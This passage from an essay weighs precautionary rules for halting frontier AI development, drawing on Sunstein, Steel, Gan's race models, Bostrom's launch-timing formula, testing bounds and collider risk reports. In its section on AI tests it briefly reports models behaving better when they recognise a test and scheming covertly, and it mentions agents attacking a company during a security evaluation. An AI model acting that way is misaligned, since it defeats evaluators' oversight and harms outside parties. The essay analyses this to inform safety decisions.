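The philosopher Neil Manson gave a very general version of this objection in 2002. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that he splits every precautionary principle into a damage condition (what harm we fear), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence has to be) and a remedy. In his "catastrophe principle", the feared harm is a catastrophe, and the knowledge condition is as weak as it can be, requiring only that the catastrophe is possible for all we know.

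Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle resembles a familiar reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended Christian belief as a precaution, because unbelievers might suffer forever. But for all we know, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe in order to be safe. The bare possibility of damnation then counts against belief as well as for it. Similarly, any precaution might lead to catastrophe in the long run, so the principle forbids the precaution too.

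The disqualification rule avoids this version of the objection because it requires a credible threat. However, Turner and Hartzell point out that we want a precautionary principle for cases where evidence is scarce, and the more evidence we demand before a threat counts, the less useful the principle is in those cases. The requirement also helps only if the dangers of the precaution are less credible than those of the activity.

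In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) considers a strong precautionary principle that requires regulation whenever a risk meets a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility. He argues that it forbids "all courses of action, including inaction", because regulation can create risks of its own. A ban on nuclear power, for example, may lead a country to burn more coal.

Sunstein's discussion of arsenic in American drinking water shows how the strong precautionary principle leads to paralysis. In the worst case, the old limit of 50 parts per billion would kill over 100 people a year. A new limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. But spending on regulation makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. On the lowest estimate Sunstein cites, every $7 million spent leads to one death, so the new limit might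 kill almost 30 people a year. He accepts that these estimates are disputed, but the strong principle doesn't require settled evidence. It therefore forbids both limits, because either might cause deaths. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he concludes that such a principle leads "in no directions at all".

An official who compared the two figures wouldn't be paralysed. Paralysis comes from treating each risk as decisive by itself, which the disqualification rule also does, but only for catastrophes. Neither thirty deaths nor the loss of ordinary benefits from stopping would trigger it. To use the rule against a halt in AI development, a critic has to show how the halt could lead to a disaster on the same scale as the one it is meant to prevent.

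### How a halt could lead to catastrophe

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. Much of his argument concerns illness and ageing, but he also thinks existential risk from other sources will probably grow as other powerful technologies appear. He and others describe several ways a halt could make things worse.

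**A less careful developer takes the lead.** Bostrom warns that without tight global enforcement, AI development would continue only in the least cooperative states and in secret programmes. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a milder case in which one country leads another by six months. The follower gets about 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

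In this model, a short unilateral pause can reduce the risk of catastrophe, particularly if the leading country spends it on safety research. The chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 71% if the leading country pauses for 12 months and uses the freed computing power to serve customers, and 29% if it spends those months on safety research.

A rule closer to the disqualification rule, under which the leader limits its own monthly risk, does much worse. It lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe, calculated without the follower, from 75% to 65%, but raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader mainly in the last and most dangerous stage, which gives the follower time to catch up when the follower's systems are also at their most dangerous.

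Gan takes the 75% from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes many of the other inputs, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If both countries instead continue to the end, racing leads to catastrophe 99% of the time, and the 12-month pause reduces this only to 94%. But the model does show that a country can reduce the risk from its own AI while increasing the risk to everyone, including itself.

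*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reason to doubt that a careful country should therefore race. Racing means giving safety a lower priority. AI also poses several independent catastrophic risks, and a leader that learned to align its systems would remove only one of them. Someone could still misuse those systems years later. A careful leader would therefore save us only if it stayed careful during the race and dealt with the other risks afterwards.

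If chip factories keep working during a halt, developers will have far more computing power when it ends. They could then improve their systems faster than anyone can test them. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, adds that a moratorium might leave many developers just below the forbidden level, ready to race each other once it ends.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tests this worry by separating the danger of having a system in use, which grows each month, from the danger of moving to a more capable one. After a pause, a developer with more chips passes through the later stages faster and spends less time at each dangerous level. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month period of rapid progress lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety.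 A pause that starts after about month 13 raises that chance, because the developer spends the year running a system that is already dangerous.

However, Gan assumes that the danger of moving to a more capable system depends on how far capability rises, not how fast. If sudden progress is more dangerous than slow progress of the same size, the accumulated chips could still make the pause harmful. That was the original worry, so the model clarifies the disagreement without settling it. A treaty could also restrict the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes limiting both computing power and research into better algorithms, since progress in either can make up for limits on the other.

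Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to help counter new bioweapons and avoid wars. If a halt delayed that help and someone released an engineered virus in the meantime, the halt would have contributed to the disaster.

But faster AI progress might also bring the virus sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that in some fields, defences depend more than threats on physical work, which AI is less able to speed up. For example, an AI system might help design a pathogen in a week, while a vaccine factory would still take months to build. In those fields, a halt would give defenders time. Bostrom acknowledges that timing matters, since waiting does more harm if AI systems have already spread bioweapons or destabilised relations between states. This is a reason to halt early or not at all, but neither he nor the paper estimates how a halt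 would change the chance of a pandemic.

**Enforcement could concentrate power or provoke conflict.** A national moratorium that exempts the armed forces could move AI development into the military and, Bostrom thinks, make it easier for a government to seize power illegally. An international ban without exceptions avoids some of these risks, but he worries that the system needed to enforce it could become totalitarian. A state that refused to join might also treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war. Even peaceful inspections can be hard for states to accept. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to verify it can threaten a country's security.

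Continuing AI development may also concentrate power. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that checks and balances work only while no one can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others", and a company or government with the best AI might be able to do that. Bostrom calls his own comparison of different kinds of pause "the merest schematics". On present evidence, we can't say whether enforcing a halt or continuing is more likely to end in tyranny.

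### Are the two dangers really alike?

A defender of the disqualification rule can accept that a halt carries some risk but deny that this risk is as serious as the risk of going ahead. She might point to four differences.

The first issue is whether the danger of stopping is credible. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people need an exceptionally good case for dismissing a catastrophic risk, because dismissing a real one would be so harmful. This supports taking AI risk seriously, but anyone who accepts it should also be slow to dismiss the possibility that a halt leads to catastrophe.

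If only one company halts, the danger of stopping is almost as credible as the danger of continuing, because the feared catastrophe is the same. A company that stops because it might lose control of its system must also think that a rival could lose control of a similar one, though it can doubt that its halt would make this more likely. An international halt that covers the rival removes most of this danger, as long as verification works. The remaining dangers, such as an abrupt restart or a tyrannical enforcement agency, are less credible than the danger of continuing because they depend on longer chains of assumptions and have less evidence behind them.

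The defender might also say that a halt can be reversed and extinction can't. A company can reverse its decision to halt, but the defender's argument requires that the consequences be reversible too. If a rival's AI kills everyone, the company that stopped can't undo that by starting again. Losing only the lead is less final. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader waits for three years while the follower secretly overtakes it, but the leader still finishes first after restarting because the follower no longer has anyone to copy.

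An international halt removes that danger but is harder to lift. Bostrom fears that a strictly enforced ban could become permanent, since there would be nowhere left to develop AI. People in good health might also keep preferring to wait, and by the time they were old, a new healthy generation would be making the decision and would prefer to wait too. Setting a review date or a condition for ending the ban would make that less likely.

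Failing to halt can be hard to reverse too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that tracking all AI chips becomes harder as they spread. A government that waits for better evidence may be unable to enforce a halt by the time it decides it needs one. Reversibility is therefore a reason to favour an international halt that can be ended, and perhaps a unilateral pause shorter than the leader's head start, but not an indefinite unilateral halt.

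A third difference is between causing harm and failing to prevent it. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to rescue them. A company that releases a deadly AI system would cause the deaths, whereas a company that stops would at most fail to prevent a rival from causing them. According to the same summary, Ord thinks people who impose enormous risks on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence, and a company that stops is not imposing its own system on anyone.

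This difference is real for a company that stops voluntarily. It helps a government less because, as Steel explains in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, introducing a regulation is itself an action. If a ban does harm, the government has helped to cause it. The difference is weakest for an international halt enforced by threats, since the enforcing states would bear much of the responsibility for a resulting war. It also concerns blame more than safety, since a company that stops could be blameless and still make extinction more likely.

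Finally, the defender might say that we understand the world without more powerful AI better than the world with it. Sunstein would be suspicious of this argument. He thinks strong precaution seems to give guidance partly because people notice losses from a change more than benefits they never receive, and worry more about unfamiliar risks than familiar ones, even when the familiar ones are larger.

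Familiarity can still be good evidence, since we have some idea of how people have coped with pandemics and wars. But after a unilateral halt, the world would be less familiar because other people would still be building the same systems. An international halt would keep us closer to the present, especially if it started before AI had changed much, though people would keep finding new uses for existing models and inventing other dangerous technologies. The evidence from familiarity therefore still applies to an early international halt, but it weakens the longer the halt lasts.

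### Steel's consistency requirement

Steel thinks precaution can avoid paralysis, but not in the ways its defenders usually suggest. One suggestion is to ignore threats below some fixed standard of evidence. This fails whenever the dangers of the precaution also meet the standard. Another, from the philosopher Per Sandin, is to consider only the danger salient in the context. For example, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is taking a precaution against infection, not against resistant bacteria. Steel replies that resistant bacteria are obviously relevant to whether surgeons should prescribe antibiotics, and that nothing justifies leaving them out.

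His own answer relies on proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. He divides this into two requirements. Consistency means that the principle used to justify a precaution must not also be a reason against it. Efficiency means that we should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

The standard of evidence, the harm and the remedy in the precautionary principle can all vary from case to case, but we have to apply the same version to the remedy as to the threat. Steel's example is a pre-emptive war, such as the US invasion of Iraq in 2003. If every version that recommends the war also recommends against it because of the harm it might do, precaution can't justify the war. The same reasoning would apply to bombing a rival's data centre.

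To apply the test to AI, we need to decide which risks count against each option. The table compares three answers. The first column is Manson's catastrophe principle. The second rules out an option if any credible catastrophe might follow it, unless someone can show that the catastrophe's probability is below the tolerance limit. The third counts a catastrophe against an option only if the option makes it more likely.

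| | Any possible catastrophe counts | Any credible, unbounded catastrophe counts | Only credible, unbounded risk that the option adds counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Unilateral halt | forbidden | forbidden: a rival may build the system | forbidden if it credibly helps a less careful rival take the lead |
| Verified international halt | forbidden | forbidden: a country may cheat | permitted, unless enforcement or an abrupt restart poses a credible threat |

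The second column may seem harsh on a verified halt, but verification is unlikely to reduce the danger of cheating to 0.1%. In Gan's main example, each country gets 2.5 units of value if both halt, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if it is caught and the race resumes. If q is the chance of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

1 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q) ≤ 2.5

which means that q must be at least 32%. Inspectors can therefore deter a country that thinks this way by catching about one cheat in three. But if a country cheated anyway, it would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 0.1% would take roughly ten times as much monitoring as either country would be willing to pay for. A successful cheat might not cause a catastrophe, but nobody can bound the chance that it would.

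The halt also becomes harder to maintain. Gan assumes that both countries keep acquiring chips, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster. The time needed to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the halt to less than six after two years. In the example, monitoring is worth its cost for about 19 months, or about 32 if that cost halves. Restricting chips as well would slow this process.

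If we use the second column, the disqualification rule forbids every option, as Sunstein predicted. Steel would reject that version, because he thinks a precautionary rule should never let uncertainty prevent us from acting against a serious threat.

The third column fits the purpose of the disqualification rule better, since the rule limits the risk that an activity creates. On this reading, the possibility of cheating doesn't count against an international halt in the same way, because without an agreement, a country that would cheat would presumably build the system openly. Any danger that the halt adds does count, such as a war over enforcement. The evidence for those dangers currently seems weaker than the evidence for loss of control, so the rule can support a verified international halt without also ruling it out. That would change if the halt relied on military threats.

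Efficiency then favours the effective halt with the smallest drawbacks. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* replies that even a five-year pause might be too short.

A single government can propose an international halt but can't impose one on its own. If its rivals refuse, and it has good reason to think they are less careful, the third column forbids both of its remaining options. The government then can't use the rule to choose between them, so it has to compare the two dangers directly.

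Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, turns risk-avoidance into a calculation that the government could use here. One version squares the probability of the better outcome, which gives more weight to the worse one. Suppose proceeding has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 106, a unilateral halt has a 94% chance of an outcome worth 100, and both otherwise end in extinction, which counts as zero. Proceeding then looks slightly better by ordinary expected value, at 95.4 against 94. Squaring the probabilities gives about 86 for proceeding and 88 for the halt, so the halt looks better. But if the halt were the more dangerous option, the same method would count that against it.

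Buchak argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should weight bad outcomes as heavily as a reasonable person could. Her method needs probabilities, which a government may not have. But even without a credible upper bound on the risk of stopping or of continuing, the government could start by asking whether its rivals really are less careful, how long they would need to catch up, and what it could learn about safety before they did.

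## Counting the benefits given up

Even if a halt creates no new danger, some people will die whom a better AI system could have saved. The disqualification rule doesn't count these deaths. Ignoring them would be reasonable if we cared little about the gains, which is Rawls's second condition, but the rule doesn't include that condition.

### Putting the burden of proof on restriction

In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), the transhumanist philosopher Max More proposes a replacement for the precautionary principle. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome limits such as ageing. More tells decision-makers to "Account for the costs of restrictions and lost opportunities as fully as direct effects". Econlib (2007) connects this with the economist's idea of opportunity cost: the progress a ban prevents is a real loss, even though nobody sees it.

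Many supporters of precaution could accept that much. But More also reverses the burden of proof, which he thinks "belongs to those who propose restrictive measures". He would consider a restriction only if the possible harm is severe and significantly probable, and he puts "known and proven threats" ahead of "hypothetical risks". A government that can't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe can't show that the probability is significant, so under More's principle it should let the developer go ahead.

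Max More claims that widespread precaution in the past would have deprived us of chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. This may be a fair objection to one version of precaution he attacks, which forbids any new technology until scientists prove it harmless. The disqualification rule would have allowed X-rays, because nobody had a credible case that they might kill everyone. He also prefers to deal with side effects through compensation and repair, which might work for a polluted river but not for extinction.

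*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) defends a permissive policy for AI. Howell argues that nobody can foresee how generative AI will affect complicated human societies, so regulators can't prevent unexpected harms by managing risks in advance. "Some harm is inevitable as society learns about these new applications and use contexts," she writes. She recommends rules for specific uses, ways to redress harm after it happens, and insurance. These measures seem sensible for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but Howell also lists threats to human survival among the fears about AI, and insurance couldn't compensate anyone if one of those came true.

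### How large would the risk have to be?

Sunstein describes break-even analysis, which can sometimes settle the matter without deciding who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a cybersecurity regulation would cost $100 million and bring benefits of somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. A government should adopt it, even with no idea where in that range the benefits lie. Similarly, when a probability is unknown, we can work out how high it would have to be to justify a precaution, then ask whether the real figure is likely to be higher or lower.

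For example, suppose a year's delay to a frontier AI system would cost 10 million lives, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. Delay pays if

reduction in probability × 8 billion > 10 million

so it has to lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.125 percentage points. The size of the risk itself doesn't matter here. If the risk is 20% and would still be 20% in a year, waiting costs 10 million lives and achieves nothing. If it is 0.5% and a year of research would bring it down to 0.3%, waiting saves 16 million lives on average and is worth the cost.

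The table shows how far a year's delay must lower the probability under other assumptions.

| Lives lost through a year's delay | Catastrophe kills 8 billion | Catastrophe kills 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0125 points | 0.125 points |
| 10 million | 0.125 points | 1.25 points |
| 62 million | 0.78 points | 7.8 points |

The last row is roughly the number of people who die in a year, based on Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. If we count only lives, and the delay itself doesn't kill anyone, a year's delay can't lead to more deaths than that. So a year's delay that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth it even if AI would have prevented every death that year.

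We can also reverse the method and ask how bad the catastrophe would have to be to justify the benefits given up. In one of Gan's scenarios, an AI company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development plan a little late. Its computing power has grown by then, so it needs a smaller share for development and can use the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan doesn't put a value on the catastrophe. But a cut of 67 percentage points is worth that loss if the catastrophe would be worse than losing about a fifth of the value of those services, and permanently losing control of AI surely would be. The 67-point figure is doubtful because it depends on a minimum productivity for safety research that nobody has measured.

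### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom calculates in more detail what people lose by waiting for superintelligence. He counts only people alive now and looks mainly at how long they live. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, giving a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

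If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, a launch raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting. People keep dying while we wait, but safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, r the continuous rate at which research lowers it, m₀ the present death rate (1/40 a year) and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best time to launch, in years from now, is

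t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, we should launch immediately. The formula gives the following waits, where "10% a year" means the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
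| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The waits tend to be longest when research moves at a moderate pace. When research is very slow, waiting achieves little unless the risk is extremely high, and when it is fast, the work is soon done.

Rearranging the formula shows how much risk remains at the best time to launch. If we wait at all, we should launch when the risk has fallen to

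(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

no matter how high it was at the start. That is about 19% if the risk falls by 10% a year, and about 3% if it halves every year. Waiting until it reached the 0.1% limit used in the earlier examples would make sense only if research halved the risk every ten days or so. On Bostrom's assumptions, the disqualification rule is therefore much too strict.

The basic model probably overestimates the harm of a short wait, though. A death rate of 1 in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are unlikely to die soon. At the real death rate, if the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting another year is worthwhile until the risk is down to about 6%. That threshold would rise during a long wait, as the people now alive grew older.

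Bostrom's more elaborate models change how long to wait without overturning the general result. People should wait longer if they care less about each extra year as their lives get longer, but should move sooner if life after superintelligence would also be much better. He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, and to slow down after they have solved the easier problems. The best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then often to finish the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

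In another version, the launch date depends on periodic tests. The developer launches soon if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. Like the disqualification rule, this makes permission depend on evidence, but the evidence is weak because Bostrom's tests usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

### Whose interests count?

Bostrom doesn't endorse the assumption that only existing people matter, and he says his models don't support any particular policy on their own. But most of the published criticism concerns that assumption. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, also doubts that Bostrom has captured what existing people want. He guesses that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks developers should get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence,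 and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

Commenters on Bostrom's paper add that people alive today want their children to flourish and humanity to continue. Bostrom replies that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, and that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future generations. People may care much less about the distant future than about themselves and still care enough to change the best launch date. One commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, that moves the best launch date from about 9 years away to almost 20, and the remaining risk drops from 19% to 6%.

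Giving future people equal weight makes a much bigger difference. If extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives, a year's delay during which 10 million people die has to lower the risk by only about 0.009 percentage points. Haggstrom quotes a much stronger claim that Bostrom himself made in 2013, that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. On that valuation, the delay is justified if it lowers the risk by one in a billion and a terrible mistake if it raises the risk by the same amount. The deaths during the delay therefore hardly matter compared with its overall effect on human survival.

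*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares the danger of launching AGI with the other threats to humanity that accumulate while we wait. It finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be rational, but warns that any such estimate is very speculative. Suppose those other threats have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and the AI risk again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. To give humanity the best chance of surviving, we should wait about 38 years, until the AI risk is just under 1%. If the other threats have only a 0.01% chance of destroying humanity each year, we should wait about 60 years, until the AI risk is just under 0.1%. A limit as strict as 0.1% can therefore make sense for someone who cares mainly about the survival of humanity and thinks the other threats are small.

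*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* opposes giving extinction so much extra weight and favours judging AI with "the standard tools we apply to other policy questions". The 0.125-point threshold still applies under those tools, because killing 8 billion living people would be an enormous loss.

### How well do we know the benefits?

The benefits of superintelligence are often as speculative as the harms. To give everyone 1,400 years of life, it would have to cure ageing, and the treatment would have to reach the whole world. Bostrom expects clinical trials and slow distribution to delay medical advances from AI systems just short of superintelligence, and some of the same delays would probably affect those from superintelligence. Several commenters doubt that whoever controlled such a system would share its benefits. Some fear outcomes worse than death, such as permanent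 servitude. Bostrom's comparison of long life with extinction leaves these outcomes out.

More's preference for proven threats over hypothetical ones isn't enough to justify going ahead, because although cancer is a proven threat, a superintelligence that cures it is hypothetical. If a year's delay has only a 1 in 10 chance of causing 10 million deaths, and otherwise causes none, the expected loss is 1 million lives and the threshold falls to 0.0125 percentage points.

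Narrower AI systems, built for tasks such as finding drugs, might also deliver some of the benefits. If they could save 8 million of the 10 million lives, refusing the more general system would mean losing only the other 2 million, and a delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than 0.025 percentage points. Bostrom agrees that this kind of medical progress could justify a longer wait. In his basic model, raising remaining life expectancy without superintelligence from 40 years to 80 would lengthen the wait from 9 years to about 15 and lower the risk at launch from 19% to 10%.

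One commenter complains that Bostrom never estimates how likely such progress is. Replying to another commenter, Bostrom says that longevity medicine has advanced slowly so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Narrow systems can be dangerous too, since one that designs drugs might help someone design a poison. But a system that does one job has fewer possible routes to catastrophe for an assessor to check, so its developer should find it easier to meet the disqualification rule.

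### When break-even analysis gives no answer

Break-even analysis works only if we can put limits on the numbers. Sunstein imagines a technology whose costs and benefits could each range from zero to $900 billion or far more, with no probabilities for any outcome. He concedes that the method can't help in that case.

Suppose delaying AI by a year could lead to anywhere from 1 million to 62 million deaths. The threshold for a worthwhile delay is then a reduction in extinction risk of between 0.0125 and 0.78 percentage points. The delay would be worthwhile anywhere in that range if researchers could show that a year of safety work lowers the risk by at least one point, and nowhere in it if they could show that the work lowers the risk by less than 0.01 points. But if the reduction could be anything from zero to five points, we can't tell whether the delay is worthwhile. And if we also count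 benefits other than saved lives, the loss could be equivalent to more than 62 million lives.

We are roughly in that position with loss of control, because nobody knows how much a year of safety research would lower the risk. Here More would let the developer proceed, while a follower of the disqualification rule would stop it. Measuring what safety research achieves would probably help more to get past this disagreement than another estimate of the total risk, since a delay is worth only as much as the reduction in risk it brings.

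## Asking for an upper bound instead of a best estimate

A developer can satisfy the disqualification rule by showing that the probability of a catastrophe is below the tolerance limit, without knowing what that probability is. Similarly, an engineer can certify a bridge for 40-tonne lorries without knowing what load would bring it down, as long as she is sure it would take more than 40 tonnes.

An upper bound is easier to produce than a good estimate, because the developer can replace anything it doesn't know with a pessimistic assumption. If it can't tell how many criminals will try to misuse its system, it can assume that they all will. The bound may be far above the true risk, but that doesn't matter if it is still under the limit. Getting a bound is still hard, because it also has to cover any routes to catastrophe that the assessor has missed.

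### Thousands of trials without a failure

The most direct way to get a bound is to run the system many times and see whether it fails. Suppose each trial has the same probability p of failure and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n, as it was for the gambler who risks ruin on every bet. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

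(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 such trials, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the system fails once in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so reaching 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials.

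These figures are for a single trial, whereas a tolerance limit usually covers a whole deployment. Suppose a company expects its system to carry out a million tasks and wants the chance of any disaster to be below 0.1%. The chance per task then has to be below one in a billion, and showing that it is takes three billion tests without a disaster.

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before it came up for frontier AI. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing couldn't establish the very low failure rates that such software needs. Aviation's limit is one failure in a billion flight-hours. To show that software meets it, the rule of three requires three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about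 340 years.

Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how quickly the program improves as programmers fix its bugs, but they found that this still takes far too much testing. The other is to have several teams write separate versions of the program and let the versions vote. If two versions each failed once in 10,000 hours, independently of each other, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But different programmers can make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that the versions fail independently at such low rates would again take an impractical amount of testing.

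Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. If we start with no real opinion about a program's failure rate, and it then runs for a time t without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time s is roughly

t / (t + s)

A program that has run for a year without failing has about a 50% chance of getting through another year. To be 99.9% sure that it won't fail in the next three months, we would need to have seen it run for almost 250 years without failing. An engineer can start from a more favourable opinion if she knows that the program is simple and its programmers were careful. But most of her confidence then comes from that opinion, which she has to defend with other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining several kinds of evidence would help, but not enough to reach the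 levels that the most critical systems need.

Neither paper implies that aircraft software is unsafe. A program can be extremely reliable without anyone being able to demonstrate it in advance.

### Why AI tests break the assumptions

The rule of three works only if the trials are independent, resemble real use, and test the same system that people will use. Tests of frontier AI often meet none of these conditions.

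If a tester writes 30,000 prompts by varying 100 basic scenarios, we might learn little more than we would from 100 independent trials. The upper bound would then be about 3% instead of 1 in 10,000.

Real use also includes requests that testers didn't think of. Suppose 1% of requests are of an untested kind, and the system fails on a tenth of them. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 1,000, ten times the bound that 30,000 clean tests seemed to establish. Deliberate misuse is worse still, because an attacker keeps trying until he finds a request that works, rather than choosing at random, and can then use it again.

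Developers also keep changing their systems. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, define the system under test as a particular model version together with its surrounding software and its permissions. If any of these changes, they want the developer to validate the system again before restoring its full permissions. This is sensible, but it may be very expensive if each update requires 30,000 trials.

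Unlike aircraft software, an AI model might behave better because it has noticed that someone is testing it. If it does, running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. Thirty thousand trials without a failure would show how the model behaves when it recognises a test, but we would still know little about how it behaves otherwise.

Barrett and colleagues list this among the open objections to Google DeepMind's safety argument that its model lacked the stealth and awareness of its own situation needed to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing a goal that its developer or user didn't intend). They also object that some of the tests were deliberately unrealistic, and that extra tools or memory could give the model abilities it didn't have during testing. They expect arguments of this kind to stop working for the most capable systems, and cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's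 agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. That incident also shows that realistic tests can do harm, so a developer can't always make up for a weak bound by running more realistic tests.

### Letting nature run the trials

We can sometimes get a much tighter upper bound from theory, particularly if similar events have already occurred naturally. The best-known examples come from particle colliders.

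In 1999, some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at the Brookhaven laboratory in the United States, might destroy the Earth. One worry was that it would create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek had publicly called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but questions about safety spread through the media. The laboratory's director then asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a report.

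In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explain that strangelets would be dangerous only if four things were true. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough, those lumps would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make them. Jaffe and his colleagues thought each of these was unlikely.

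They also considered the fear that a collision might make empty space collapse into a different state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. To bound this risk, they counted similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that constantly hit each other and everything else. About 10^47 comparable collisions have already happened in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us, and RHIC would add only about 2 × 10^11. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper bound of 2 × 10^−36 on the chance that RHIC would cause such a collapse. The reasoning is much the same as the rule of three, with natural collisions as the trials.

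The comparison is less straightforward for strangelets. The Moon has survived about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei, but debris from a cosmic ray moves much faster than debris from a collider, so a strangelet might break up on the Moon but survive in a laboratory. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz therefore looked at collisions in open space, which could produce slow strangelets. New stars would sweep these up and explode, so the observed number of exploding stars limits how many slow strangelets there can be. This put the risk at no more than 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten-year life. But as Jaffe and colleagues point out, a strangelet might decay before it reached a star and still last long enough to do damage on Earth.

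Each bound therefore depends on assumptions about something nobody has ever seen. "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions," they write. They based their conclusion that RHIC was safe mainly on theory.

Some physicists had also said that the bounds were reassuring enough by themselves. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argues that they weren't, and that we should judge a bound by asking whether we would go ahead if the true risk were that high. With a world population of 6 billion, a risk of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths. Kent doubts that anyone would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

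The most pessimistic of the Moon-based bounds was 1 in 100,000, which corresponds to 60,000 expected deaths. In the first version of their report, the Brookhaven physicists had put this bound at 1 in 10,000 and said it left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew that description after Kent criticised it. In a 2015 note, he adds that if the risk had been as high as these bounds, the Moon would still have had about a 37% chance of surviving. For 95% confidence, as in the rule of three, the bounds have to be three times higher.

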